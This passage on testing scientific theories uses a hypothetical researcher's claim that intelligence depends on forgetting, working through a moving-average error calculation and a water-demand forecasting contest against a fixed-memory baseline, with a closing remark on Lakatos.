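If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the result will reveal little about the theory. A critic can reasonably refuse a proof when the theorist claims to have a working system.

Suppose a researcher believes that intelligence depends on forgetting. In a changing world old experience becomes misleading, so she argues that a mind learns best when it forgets as fast as the world changes. A funder asks her to do something useful with this idea. That request is too loose to test the theory, because she could present any success as an answer and could never clearly fail.

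She starts with a quantity that rises by 1 unit a day and is measured daily with a random error of variance 64. A program estimates today's value by averaging the last w measurements, including today's. The random errors contribute 64/w to the expected squared error, and the measurements' average age of (w − 1)/2 days adds ((w − 1)/2)<sup>2</sup>. The total is 64 for one day of measurements, 16.8 for five and about 93 for twenty. Five days is the best choice, and a slower rise would favour averaging over more days.

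The funder should accept this as evidence that the idea is precise and sometimes correct. But it is a result about averages, which does not settle her claim about minds. They therefore agree on the practical task of forecasting daily water demand in ten towns whose records she has not seen. Her program must work out for itself how fast to forget, and within a year it must beat an otherwise identical program with a fixed memory in at least eight of the towns. If the two programs were equally good and the towns independent, hers would do this by luck only about 5 per cent of the time.

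The comparison with a fixed memory tests the theory itself. Her program might beat the water company's own forecasts in every town, while the fixed-memory version does just as well. The company would then have a better forecasting program, but she would have no new evidence about forgetting.

If she loses, she may reply that demand in these towns changes too slowly for forgetting to matter. Lakatos would allow this if it led to a new prediction, for example that her program will win in seaside resorts that fill up every summer. The funder could then test that prediction. A win would support her claim about forgetting in forecasts, but she would need results on very different tasks to show that forgetting has much to do with intelligence.
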